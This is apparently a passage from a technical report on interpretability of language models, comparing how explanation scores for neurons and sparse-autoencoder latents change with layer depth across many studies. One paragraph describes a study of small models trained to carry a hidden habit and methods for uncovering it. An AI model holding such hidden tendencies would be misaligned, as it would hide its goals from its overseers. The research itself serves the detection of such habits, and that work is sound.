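Bricken and colleagues had already tried a random network in 2023, with a different outcome. They trained an SAE on a one-layer language model with random weights and found many latents for single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Other latents activated on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find explanations for them that made much sense. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone provides.

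The two studies agree that random networks produce single-token latents, but they differ on how well the other latents can be explained, perhaps partly because they trained their SAEs on different parts of the network. Heap and colleagues used the residual stream, which carries each token's embedding forward through every layer. Bricken and colleagues used the neurons inside a feed-forward network, where a random matrix and a non-linear step have already scrambled the embedding. Bricken and colleagues also judged the latents by reading through examples, which can reveal that a latent is trivial when an average AUROC cannot.

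Karvonen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, also found that trained and random networks differed. They used networks trained on records of chess and Othello moves, and checked whether SAE latents matched known facts about the board. The position of a piece usually depends on many earlier moves, so a random network is unlikely to do well on this test through latents that respond only to the current token.

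In a later version of the Pythia study, presented at the 2026 ICLR conference, Heap and colleagues claim that trained and random networks get similar scores only "in many settings". They also say that SAEs may well capture something in trained networks that random ones lack, but that average explanation scores aren't enough to show it. They used only Pythia networks and text from the RedPajama collection. They scored SAE latents rather than neurons, so the falling scores of GPT-2 XL's neurons still lack a random baseline.

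### Randomising the SAE

The SAE itself could also make good scores easy to get. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and made parts of the SAE random. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent activates, and a decoder, which holds the directions that the latents add to the reconstruction. In one version, they let the decoder directions move only slightly from their random starting points. In another, they froze the encoder directions at random values and trained only the decoder and the activation thresholds.

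Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 latents from each SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with a balanced detection test. The SAE with the restricted decoder averaged 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. They take this as a sign that high explanation scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful directions.

The restriction is looser than it sounds, however. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start r, so it could be as different as

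d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r and u have length 1 and u is any direction at right angles to r. Training could choose u freely among more than 2,000 dimensions, and the encoder was free to learn when each latent should activate. With the encoder directions fixed, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7. Explanation scores therefore do drop when the activations of the latents are set mostly at random.

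Evidence on whether SAE quality affects depth trends is mixed. Heap and colleagues found that a very small SAE on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model reconstructed activations much worse but got similar explanation scores. It had only twice as many latents as dimensions, with four active per token. However, training SAEs on too little text greatly lowered scores in the later layers of the same model. Checking SAE quality at only one depth, such as layer 12 of Gemma, could miss such a drop.

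## Precision and recall tests of explanations

In random networks, explanations with high scores are often accurate but describe trivial latents. Precision and recall tests instead check for high-scoring explanations that are inaccurate. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons this way and found that even the highest-scoring ones were often wrong. Such errors affect a depth trend only if they are more common, or harder to notice, in some layers than in others.

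### The best-scored neurons in GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues treat an explanation as a set of strings. The explanation "years between 2000 and 2003" covers "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", and longer phrases such as "the year before 2002". An explanation is correct if the neuron's activation is above zero on every string in the set and on no other string. The set is infinite, so they tested a sample from it.

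They drew 300 neurons at random from the top 0.6 percent, roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence around each. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activates the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the activating words fit the explanation. They removed the wrong and ambiguous sentences after a manual check, which more than 95 percent passed.

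Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50, with a mean F1 of 0.56. About a third of the sentences that fit an explanation failed to activate the neuron, and half of the activating text didn't fit the explanation. Pairing the explanations with random neurons gave an F1 of zero, so the real explanations do carry information. But F1 correlated at −0.1 with the original simulation score, so the higher-scoring explanations in this group were no more accurate than the others.

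Huang and colleagues blame the random half of the original test passages, which seldom exposes an overly broad explanation, as with the "stop" neuron. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If a share p of the passages in the corpus contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

With p = 0.001, this is 0.5 percent, and the explanation can get a perfect score in the other 99.5 percent of tests. The generated sentences avoid this problem because about half of them would contain "2001", which gives a precision of about 0.5.

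Some errors look fixable. A neuron explained as "days of the week" also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it was inactive on days of the week that didn't follow "on". An explanation that mentioned "on" would have had better precision and recall. Another neuron, explained as "small or minor changes", was about as active on words for big or major changes. Huang and colleagues found at least six such cases of opposites among 100 explanations with recall errors.

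In most recall errors, the neuron also responded to a coherent but unrelated concept. These neurons are polysemantic, so a better explainer could fix the errors only by listing every concept they respond to.

A trend across layers could also come from a change in the kinds of explanations. Explanations about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. If the share of these explanations were 40 percentage points lower in a late layer than in an early one, average precision would be about 0.06 lower there.

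Vague wording also makes precision and recall hard to define. It's unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers question marks, and more than 30 percent of the GPT-2 XL explanations contain the phrase "related to". Reading such phrases broadly raises recall, because more activating text fits them, but lowers precision, because more inactive text fits them too.

### How far the GPT-2 XL result reaches

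Huang and colleagues don't report precision, recall or F1 by layer in the main text or the appendix. Their sample is probably skewed heavily towards early layers, because Lee and colleagues report that most of the 1,000 best-scoring neurons are in the first few. The errors may therefore mostly concern the layers of GPT-2 XL where scores are highest. If explanations in late layers are less overrated, correcting for the errors would make the fall in scores across layers less steep. But the results can't establish this, because Huang and colleagues tested only explanations that scored 0.8 or higher.

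The restriction to high scorers also weakens the correlation between the F1 and the original score. If the two have a correlation r over all neurons, and the scores of the selected neurons vary only u times as much as those of all neurons, a standard formula gives the correlation within the selected group as

r_selected = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

For example, with r = 0.6 and u = 0.25, the correlation drops to 0.18. Noise in the F1 score weakens the correlation further, since a precision estimated from 20 sentences has a standard error of about 0.11.

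Even so, a sample of 300 neurons would very rarely show a correlation of −0.1 if the true correlation were 0.18. So the simulation score seems to be of little use for finding the more accurate explanations among those that score high. It could still show that an explanation scoring 0.8 is more accurate than one scoring 0.2, which is closer to what a comparison of layers requires.

Counting any activation above zero as active makes the recall figure more doubtful than the precision figure. A higher threshold would probably raise recall, because GPT-4 wrote its explanations from the strongest activations. It could lower precision from 0.64 but not raise it, because every sentence that activates the neuron above the higher threshold also activates it above zero.

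Huang and colleagues also tested groups of neurons from the same layer. They trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, to predict whether text fits an explanation. F1 rose to 0.73 with the 16 neurons whose explanations were most similar to the one being tested, compared with 0.69 for 16 random neurons. Most of the relevant information was therefore available without choosing neurons by their explanations.

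### Swapping activations between inputs

Even if an explanation correctly identifies what activates a neuron, the network may not use the neuron for that concept. Huang and colleagues tested whether it does by swapping activations between inputs. Given "The year after 2023 is", a network that solves the task predicts 2024. They replaced a neuron's activation on this input with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the network uses the neuron to represent the year, the prediction should change to 2001.

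The tests covered six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, with two tasks for each concept and 256 pairs of inputs per task. About 80,000 neurons, or 27 percent of the network, have explanations that mention one of these concepts.

No single neuron changed the output in the expected way on any task, so Huang and colleagues compared groups of neurons. They selected the neurons with the highest explanation scores for a concept, an equal number of random neurons, and an equal number whose activations best tracked the concept's words. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by explanation score did about as well as the random ones. For numbers, the neurons chosen by explanation score did better than random but still far worse than those that tracked the words.

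The network had relevant neurons despite the poor result. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons that best tracked a concept's words accounted for 80 percent of the causal effect, but the explanation scores did not identify these neurons.

When Huang and colleagues swapped all of a layer's neurons, the effects were also strongest in the first layer. In middle and later layers, they had to swap several consecutive layers together to change the output. So a single layer's influence varies with depth, but this doesn't show that neurons with less influence are harder to describe.

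Huang and colleagues also tested earlier and later layers differently. They swapped activations at the word that expresses the concept for neurons in layers 1 to 24, and at the last word of the prompt for neurons in later layers. They had good reason to, because information moves between positions as the network processes text. But the choice of position could explain part of any difference between the two halves of the network.

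### Which scores detect a wrong explanation

Although Huang and colleagues published their test in 2023, precision and recall tests remain uncommon. Feldhus and Kopf's table of evaluation methods lists eleven studies under simulation and one under F1. Oikarinen and colleagues examined whether the more common scores can detect the errors that Huang and colleagues found.

Both tests start with a neuron and a correct explanation, recorded as a yes-or-no label for each input. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the yes labels, which makes the explanation too narrow. The extra-labels test adds as many wrong yes labels as there were correct ones, which makes it too broad. To pass, a scoring formula must give a score that drops by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 percent of neurons in both tests. It must also pass the same tests on idealised neurons that match their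 concept perfectly.

Most of the scores used for the layer profiles fail at least one test:

| Score | Neurons with a lower score after labels removed | Neurons with a lower score after labels added | Layer profile that used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, random sampling | 99% | 100% | GPT-2 XL |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 88% | 60% | DINOv2 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | Gemma 2 9B |
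| AUROC | 95% | 59% | Pythia |
| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% | BERT (a close variant) |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | none |

These tests cast the least doubt on the falling profile of GPT-2 XL, because its score, correlation on random text, passes both. This makes it less likely that the formula alone caused the fall, although the explainer or simulator still could have. The score used for BERT can fail to detect explanations that are too narrow, while those used for Gemma and Pythia can fail to detect explanations that are too broad.

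As an earlier example showed, balanced accuracy hardly drops when an explanation of a rare unit is too broad. If the explanation matches every input that activates the unit plus an equal number of inactive ones, balanced accuracy falls from 1 by

q / (2(1 − q))

where q is the share of inputs on which the unit is active. The loss is 0.056 for a unit active on one input in ten and shrinks roughly in proportion to q, whereas the F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 whatever q is. If late layers contain more rare units, balanced accuracy will penalise overly broad explanations less there, and this could hide a real fall across layers.

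Oikarinen and colleagues got nearly the same results when they replaced concepts with real, broader categories instead of adding labels at random, which is an artificial kind of error. They also tested how well the formulas rank correct explanations above incorrect ones for neurons with a known meaning, such as those in the output layer of an image classifier. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, F1 0.81, balanced accuracy 0.80 and AUROC 0.77. With top-and-random sampling, correlation fell to 0.66.

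### Results by layer in Gemma 2 2B

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides the layer comparison that the GPT-2 XL study lacks. It scores each explanation in four ways. Three compare the explanation with the text that activates the unit, and the fourth concerns the unit's effect on the output.

Clarity resembles the precision test of Huang and colleagues. A language model writes sentences that fit the explanation, and the score compares the unit's activations on these sentences with its activations on random natural text:

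clarity = |2·P(a₁ > a₀) − 1|

where a₁ is the activation on a generated sentence and a₀ the activation on a random one. A clarity of 0.44 usually means that the generated sentence activates the unit more strongly 72 percent of the time.

The other two scores use natural passages from different parts of the unit's activation range. A language model rates how clearly each passage expresses the concept, and unclear cases are excluded. Responsiveness applies the same formula as clarity to these passages. Purity measures the extent to which the strongest activations occur only on passages that express the concept. Puri and colleagues calculate it as an average precision, but they treat the activation as the prediction and the concept as the correct answer. In this report's terms, low purity is therefore mainly a recall problem, because the unit activates on text that the explanation doesn't cover.

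One of their examples shows why the scores can disagree. An SAE latent responds to the idiom of having something "under one's belt", but its explanation is just "belt". Clarity is low because most generated sentences about belts don't activate the latent. Responsiveness and purity are high because the natural passages rarely mention belts outside the idiom.

Their results for neurons at four depths of Gemma 2 2B are:

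| Layer | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 25 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

All three scores are lowest in layer 12, near the middle of the network, and highest in layer 20, so they do not fall steadily with depth.

Layer 20 may lead only because Puri and colleagues tuned their explanation method on that layer, which they acknowledge may have raised its scores. The effect could be large enough to account for the lead. For SAE latents at layer 20, their method beat the explanations published on Neuronpedia by 0.14 on clarity and 0.09 on purity, whereas layer 20 leads layer 3 by only 0.07 and 0.06.

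The dip at layer 12 is harder to dismiss, because its scores are also 0.12 to 0.17 below those of layer 3, and neither layer benefited from tuning. Puri and colleagues examined 50 units from layer 12 and found them highly polysemantic. The dip therefore probably reflects the neurons themselves, at least in part. Other kinds of unit may not show this dip, and *CE-Bench* found its highest scores in the middle layers of the same network.

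Whether neurons or SAE latents score higher also depends on the metric. At layer 20, neurons have higher clarity than SAE latents (0.67 against 0.57) but lower purity (0.61 against 0.69). Puri and colleagues suggest that latents respond to narrower concepts, which explainers struggle to describe precisely. A study comparing neurons and latents at several depths could therefore find different gaps depending on whether it measures clarity or purity.

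*FADE* also helps with the main weakness of the correlation that Huang and colleagues reported, which is its restricted range of scores. For neurons in layer 19 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Puri and colleagues compared a random sample of explanations with the top tenth of that sample by simulation score. The top tenth was only slightly better on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. A restricted range can't explain this result, because the random sample includes low scorers. However, the explainer had been fine-tuned on explanations with high simulation scores, so its explanations may be unusually well adapted to that test.

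### Ranking passages by activation

Random test passages can also hide errors in explanations of rarely active units. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of a latent that responds to mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles, but only on about one token in 10,000. If a random sample contains neither, the explanation "mentions of Socrates" gets perfect accuracy because the scorer correctly predicts no activation anywhere.

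An alternative, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), gives the scorer three passages, one each with high, medium and low activation. The scorer must rank them by activation using only the explanation, and guessing succeeds one time in six. For all 80 artificial features, DAME scored the correct explanation above one that swapped high and medium activations. A method that predicts activation strengths did so for 67 features, and yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22.

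Zhang and Wang use DAME to ask whether the latents that matter most are also well explained. They measure a latent's dominance as its average share of the total activation:

ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|

Across more than 600 SAEs, the scorer ordered the passages correctly in 61.8 percent of cases for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1 percent for the rest. An unweighted average therefore slightly overstates how well explanations cover the network's activations. If the dominant quarter carried 80 percent of the activation, weighting latents by dominance would lower the average by about one percentage point. A shift that small could hardly change a depth trend unless the gap between dominant and other latents were much larger in some layers.

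The gap between dominant latents and the others varies with the type of SAE. Dominant latents scored 5.9 points lower in one type and 1.7 points higher in another. Comparing layers that use different types of SAE could therefore add a small artificial difference. The SAEs cover all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small and three layers of Gemma 2 2B, but the main results group them by type rather than by layer.

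DAME doesn't replace a precision test, because most of its passages activate the latent at least weakly, so it can't measure how often an explanation fits text that doesn't activate the latent. It also leaves out rare latents. In the typical setup, Zhang and Wang search 1,600 sequences of 16 tokens and include only latents active in at least 80 of them (5 percent).

### Rare units and false alarms

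For units that rarely activate, even a low false-positive rate sharply lowers precision. Suppose a scorer using a given explanation recognises 90 percent of the passages that activate a unit and wrongly accepts 5 percent of those that don't. On a test with equal numbers of each kind of passage, its accuracy is (0.90 + 0.95)/2, or 92.5 percent.

Now suppose the unit is active in one passage in 1,000. Among 100,000 passages, 100 activate the unit and the scorer finds 90 of them. It also accepts 5 percent of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 false alarms. Precision is 90/5,085, or about 2 percent. In general, if the unit is active in a share q of passages, h is the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate,

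precision = hq / (hq + f(1 − q))

| How often the unit is active | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 passage in 2 | 0.925 | 0.95 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.925 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.925 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.925 | 0.02 |

Precision can produce a trend across layers even when the scorer performs equally well in all of them. If units are typically active in one passage in 100 in an early layer and one in 1,000 in a late layer, precision drops from 0.15 to 0.02 even though the scorer distinguishes activating from non-activating passages equally well in both layers. Balanced accuracy doesn't change. The drop in precision matters to someone who wants to find activating passages in ordinary text, but it isn't evidence that the late explanations are worse.

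The false alarms may come from the scorer rather than the explanation. If the scorer accepts 5 percent of inactive passages by mistake, a perfect explanation of the rarer unit would still have a precision of only about 2 percent. Huang and colleagues largely avoid this problem by generating sentences that fit the explanation and measuring how many activate the neuron, so their precision doesn't depend on how rare the unit is. A layer comparison could also use units that are active about equally often and report hits and false alarms separately.

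EleutherAI had the same problem when it tried to replace an SAE's encoder with written explanations. If the explanations were good enough, a language model could predict the latents' activations from them, and the network would work almost as before. In preliminary experiments on Gemma 2 9B, replacing the whole encoder this way almost completely destroyed the network's performance.

To find out why, EleutherAI tested the predictions for an SAE with 131,000 latents at layer 11. Only about 50 are active on any one token. Llama 3.1 8B was given 32 tokens of text and predicted, for each active latent and 1,000 random inactive ones, whether the latent was active on the last token. It correctly classified 42 percent of the active latents and about 90 percent of the inactive ones.

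The AUROC of these predictions was 0.82, but their F1 was only 0.24. With 21 hits and about 100 false alarms, precision was roughly 0.17. Over the whole SAE, the same error rate would produce about 13,000 false alarms, and precision would drop below 0.002. EleutherAI estimates that the model would have to correctly classify 99.9 to 99.99 percent of inactive latents to keep false alarms from overwhelming the reconstruction.

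Accepting only very confident predictions didn't solve the problem. With a cutoff of 99.9 percent confidence, the model still selected about 170 latents, and these included an active one only about 1 percent of the time.

In a separate test, EleutherAI isolated the effect of missed latents by supplying the true strength of each recognised latent and allowing no false alarms. The network's predictions still changed drastically when the model missed some of the strongest latents, even if it had found more than half of the active ones. Predicting the strengths is even harder. Among active latents, predicted and real strengths had a correlation of only about 0.2.

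Latents with higher fuzzing or detection scores were easier to classify correctly, and telling the model each latent's fuzzing score raised the share of active latents it recognised from 42 to 58 percent. But differences among very high or very low scores corresponded to little difference in accuracy. If the same is true in other layers, two layers with similar average scores could still differ in how many of their latents a reader could recognise from the explanations.

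## Scores based on a unit's effect on the output

The standard scores measure how well an explanation predicts which text activates a unit. A unit also affects the network's output, and that effect can be much easier to describe than the text that activates it. Paulo and colleagues found an example in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. The latent's detection score is 0.6, little better than guessing, but activating it makes the network produce words about reputation.

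The latent is active where the next word is likely to concern reputation, so it does follow a pattern in the input. But a scorer would have to predict the next word roughly as Gemma does to recognise those passages. Paulo and colleagues argue that this gets harder as networks become more capable, while the effect on the output may stay simple. If late layers contain more latents like this one, the standard scores could fall with depth even though each latent has a short, accurate description.

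### How intervention scoring works

Intervention scoring tests descriptions of a latent's effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues take passages that activate the latent and cut each one off at the first token where the latent is active. The network then continues each passage twice for up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the latent amplified.

The explainer works from ten separate passages. It sees which next tokens became more likely when the researchers amplified the latent, and it summarises them in a phrase such as "numbers". The scorer reads the continuations and estimates how probable the explanation z is after each one. The score is

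S = E[log p(z | amplified text)] − E[log p(z | normal text)]

where E is the average over 30 passages. If the log probability of "reputation" averages −6 after normal text and −4 after amplified text, the score is 2, which makes the explanation about seven times as probable.

Almost any latent will have an obvious effect if the intervention is strong enough. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a layer 8 latent that responds to the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no useful effect, but amplifying it strongly made the network write "school" repeatedly. That output is easy to describe but reveals little about what the latent does in ordinary text.

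Paulo and colleagues therefore compare latents at a fixed intervention strength, which they define as the average KL divergence between the normal and amplified predictions:

σ = E[Σₜ p(t) log(p(t) / p′(t))]

Here p(t) is the probability that t is the next token without the intervention, and p′(t) is the probability with it. They adjust the amplification of each latent until σ is close to a chosen value, so every latent changes the predictions by about the same amount.

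### Intervention scores at layer 32 and other depths

At layer 32, latents with low fuzzing scores tend to have slightly higher intervention scores, but the relation is weak. Even a correlation of −0.2 would mean that fuzzing scores account for only 4 percent of the variation in intervention scores. The two scores are for different explanations, one written from activating text and the other from changes in the output. The intervention score does seem to measure something, because real latents had higher intervention scores than both latents from a random SAE and real latents with shuffled explanations.

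The relation doesn't get steadily stronger towards the output either. In early layers, intervention scores are low for nearly all latents, which leaves little room for a correlation. The correlation is also weak at layer 41, the last layer, where Paulo and colleagues say the reason is less clear.

The average intervention score rises in later layers. Paulo and colleagues say this is probably because those layers are closer to the output. Closeness can't be the only reason, since latents from the random SAE have no describable effect even in late layers.

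This rise doesn't explain a fall in the standard scores, because Gemma 2 9B has no such fall. If the share of latents describable only by their effects grew in later layers, the model's fuzzing and detection scores should drop, unless some other change offset the loss. GPT-2 XL would be a better test because its scores do fall, but Paulo and colleagues didn't apply intervention scoring to it. Its individual neurons may also have effects too weak to describe, since none changed the output as expected when Huang and colleagues swapped activations.

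### Explanations written from the output

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared explanations from three sources. The first is the usual one, text that strongly activates the unit. The second is vocabulary projection, which turns the unit's direction d into a score for every token:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(d)

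LayerNorm rescales the network's final vector, and the matrix W_U then turns it into next-token scores. The explainer reads the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. Applying the same calculation to a hidden state is called the logit lens. The third source, token change, lists the tokens whose scores rise or fall the most when the unit is amplified on 32 random passages.

A latent's inputs and outputs can reveal different parts of what it does. One latent is active on text about bidding and competition, and it promotes the word "war", as in "bidding war" or "trade war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues read the input and output explanations for 100 Gemma latents for which both explanations had passed their tests. The two were similar for 41 percent of the latents and had no clear relation for 13 percent. For the rest, the output explanation was more general or added something the input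 explanation lacked.

For the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. The explanation passes if the first five produce a higher average activation. For the output test, a judge sees three sets of generated text, one from amplifying the unit and two from amplifying random units. The judge has to pick the set that fits the explanation, and would be right a third of the time by guessing.

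The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed, averaged over all layers:

| Units | Test | Activating text | Vocabulary projection | Token change | All three sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream latents | input | 56.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 66.6 |
| | output | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 | 64.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, feed-forward latents | input | 50.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 55.7 |
| | output | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 48.7 |
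| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream latents | input | 30.3 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 36.0 |
| | output | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | input | 85.6 | 71.2 | 74.0 | 86.2 |
| | output | 36.9 | 45.8 | 43.8 | 41.8 |

Among the single sources, activating text scores highest on the input test in every row, but lowest on the output test for Gemma and for the Llama neurons. This reversal does not hold for the Llama latents, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe it as holding for every network. For those latents, activating text beats vocabulary projection on the output test and ties with token change. For Gemma, the combined explanations score higher than any single source on both tests, so an explainer given only activating text misses useful information.

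The high input scores for neurons are misleading because any difference in activation counts as a pass. A neuron usually has some activation on every sentence, so even a useless explanation should pass about half the time. But a sparse latent that does not activate on any of the ten sentences fails automatically. If one layer has more latents that rarely activate than another, its input scores could be lower for that reason alone.

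Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled the same number of units from every layer, but their only specific remark about depth is that explanations from vocabulary projection do worse on the output test in early layers and gradually improve in later ones. This improvement may reflect how well the projection works at each depth rather than how easy the units are to describe.

Their method can also change which units are included in an average. They took Gemma latents with no recorded activations and ran prompts based on the latents' apparent effects. This activated 62 percent of those in the residual stream and 9 percent of those in the feed-forward layers. Most of the activated latents responded to a prompt with only a start marker and one other token, so they may matter little in normal text. Still, a standard pipeline would leave them out, and their number could differ between layers.

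### Input and output scores in every layer

Arad and colleagues give a fuller picture of how scores change with depth, using 100 latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each latent, they list the 20 tokens that vocabulary projection ranks highest. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures how much more likely the best-placed token on the list becomes when they amplify the latent after the words "In my experience,".

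In the first half of both networks, input scores tend to be high and output scores are near zero. In the last third, input scores are near zero and output scores are much higher. Both scores are low in between. Few latents score high on both, so most latents with a clear role seem to be tied to either the input or the output.

A latent can have an input score of 0 even if its inputs are easy to describe. One layer 22 latent that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, which looks like good support for the idea that late latents are best described by their effects. But a latent that was active on "she brushed her" and promoted "hair" would also have an input score of 0, because "her" isn't among the tokens it promotes, and its input pattern is simple. In Gemma 2 9B, the input scores fall to near zero in late layers while the fuzzing scores of Paulo and colleagues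 stay level. So what latents do could change across layers even if explanations predict their activations equally well.

### Explanation scores and steering

Steering means amplifying a unit to push the network's text towards a concept. If explanation scores reflect a unit's effect on the output, units with higher scores should work better for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 90 SAEs from three language models. Its interpretability score is a form of detection. Its steering score is higher when the text contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

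Kendall's rank correlation between the two scores was 0.30. If there are no ties, the SAE with the better explanation score was also better for steering in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. The correlation fell to about zero when the researchers kept only the latents that most affected the network's confidence in its next token. The correlation also depended on the SAE. It was 0.54 for SAEs with about 50 active latents per token and −0.22, not significantly different from zero, for those with about 520.

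These numbers compare whole SAEs, so they don't measure how well an individual latent's score predicts its effect. They also come from a single middle layer in each network, so we can't tell from a weak relation there whether explanation scores are even less related to steering in late layers. Arad and colleagues found that output scores help identify good steering latents even among late layers alone, so a latent's depth is a poor substitute for measuring its effect on the output.

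Feldhus and Kopf call output-based tests the most rigorous because they check whether a description matches a unit's causal effect. But the network may not normally use an effect that appears under intervention. *Parasite Features* (2026) argues that a feature can have a predictable effect without being faithful to the network's computation. A direction that separates two kinds of input can have a spurious link to another direction that changes the output. Amplifying the unit would then produce the expected text even if the network didn't rely on that link.

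### The opposite depth bias

Output-based scores may favour late layers for a mathematical reason. Suppose a unit adds a small amount a of its direction d to the residual stream. Leaving out the final normalisation, the change in the network's token scores is roughly

Δ ≈ a · W_U · J · d

where J is a matrix that describes how the remaining layers transform a small change. Vocabulary projection omits J. This does little harm near the end of the network, where few layers remain and J is close to the identity matrix. In early layers, the later steps can redirect the change or cancel it, and they may do so differently in each passage. An early unit could then affect many predictions without having one list of words that it promotes.

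Arad and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens tends to be hard to interpret in early layers, but reply that many of their early latents still have coherent token lists, with high input scores as early as layers 0 and 1. Those scores measure how well the lists match the tokens that activate the latents, which doesn't establish that the lists predict the latents' effects. The near-zero output scores in early layers could therefore still come partly from using the wrong lists.

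The Jacobian lens is a modified logit lens that corrects for changes in representation between layers. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, say it works better in early layers, and the two lenses are identical at the last layer. They tested both lenses on small language models they had trained to have a hidden habit, such as a preference for Italian food. They also tried steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

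The methods differed on which models were easiest to interpret, even among models that showed the habit about equally often. Models that acquired the habit as part of a realistic training stage were among the hardest to interpret with activation oracles and steering, but the logit lens gave a different result for the Italian food habit. The main comparison uses each method's best result from two or three layers, so it doesn't show how results change with depth. But the differences between methods make it plausible that different methods could also rank layers differently.

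Intervention scoring doesn't use the logit lens, and fixing the KL divergence stops late latents from scoring higher just because they change the predictions more. But some changes are still easier to describe than others. An early latent might raise the probability of "bank" in one passage and "seven" in another, while a late latent raises the probability of "reputation" in both. The late latent would score higher at the same intervention strength because its effect is simpler, even if the inputs that activate the two latents are equally easy to describe.

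Later layers may also score higher partly because the explanations of early latents are poor. In *From Input to Output*, revised explanations nearly closed the gap in output scores between layers 0 and 24, so the first explanations had apparently missed effects of the early latents that could be described.

Counting a unit as describable if its explanation passes either an input test or an output test could remove the decline across layers, but the resulting flat trend could itself be an artifact. Suppose 80 percent of early units and 60 percent of late ones pass the input test. If half of the remaining late units pass the output test and none of the remaining early ones do, both groups end up at 80 percent. If the output test hardly works in early layers, though, late units have two chances to pass and early units effectively have one. Shuffling the explanations within each layer, as Paulo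 and colleagues did, would show how many units pass by chance, but it wouldn't correct for the late units' position next to the output.

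## Measurements that use no written explanation

Input tests and output tests both start from a written explanation, so a weak explainer can lower either kind of score. Some methods avoid this by having a judge compare passages directly, or by calculating a score from the activations. If a depth trend also appears without a written explanation, the explainer can't have caused it. These measurements show clearly that early and late units respond to different kinds of things, but their results differ on which layers are easiest to understand.

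### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, propose a test called intruder detection. A judge, either a person or a language model, sees five passages of 32 tokens each. Four activate the latent being tested, all with similar strength. The fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. The test marks the active tokens in the four activating passages and randomly chosen tokens in the intruder. The judge must pick the intruder, and guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time.

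For the "stop" unit, four passages would have a mark on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and the fifth would have one on an unrelated word. The judge doesn't have to put the pattern into words. Paulo and Belrose count a latent as interpretable if people can intuitively tell its activating passages from others, even if they can't sum up its meaning in a sentence.

People tested on 56 latents from SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model, found the intruder 65 percent of the time on average. A third of the latents scored above 80 percent, and one in seven scored below 30 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.84, although people mostly found the latents easier than Claude did. Llama 3.1 8B got only 27 percent right, so the test still depends on a capable judge.

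With a language model as judge, intruder scores had a correlation of 0.74 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores. Latents with good explanation scores therefore tend to have passages that visibly share something. But intruder and detection scores share only about a third of their variation, so a trend across layers in detection scores might not appear in intruder scores.

Paulo and Belrose used SAEs from layers 9, 15, 21 and 27 but report the results for all four together. Even separate results could show only a large trend, because the sample has about 14 latents per layer. If latent scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, which fits the spread they describe, the difference between two layers' mean scores has a standard error of about 0.09. The sample also leaves out the first few layers, where Gemma's explanation scores were lowest.

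Intruder detection is lenient towards polysemantic units. Suppose a unit responds equally often to two unrelated concepts, and a perfect judge picks at random among the passages that match no other. Half of the time, the four genuine passages split 4–0 or 2–2 between the concepts, and the intruder is the only odd one out. The other half of the time they split 3–1, which leaves two odd passages and a 50 percent chance of picking the right one. The expected score is

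0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

An explanation that names only one of the concepts would have a recall of 0.5. With ten equally common concepts, the expected intruder score drops to 0.29. If late layers contain more units with two or three meanings, intruder scores could stay fairly high there while explanation scores fall.

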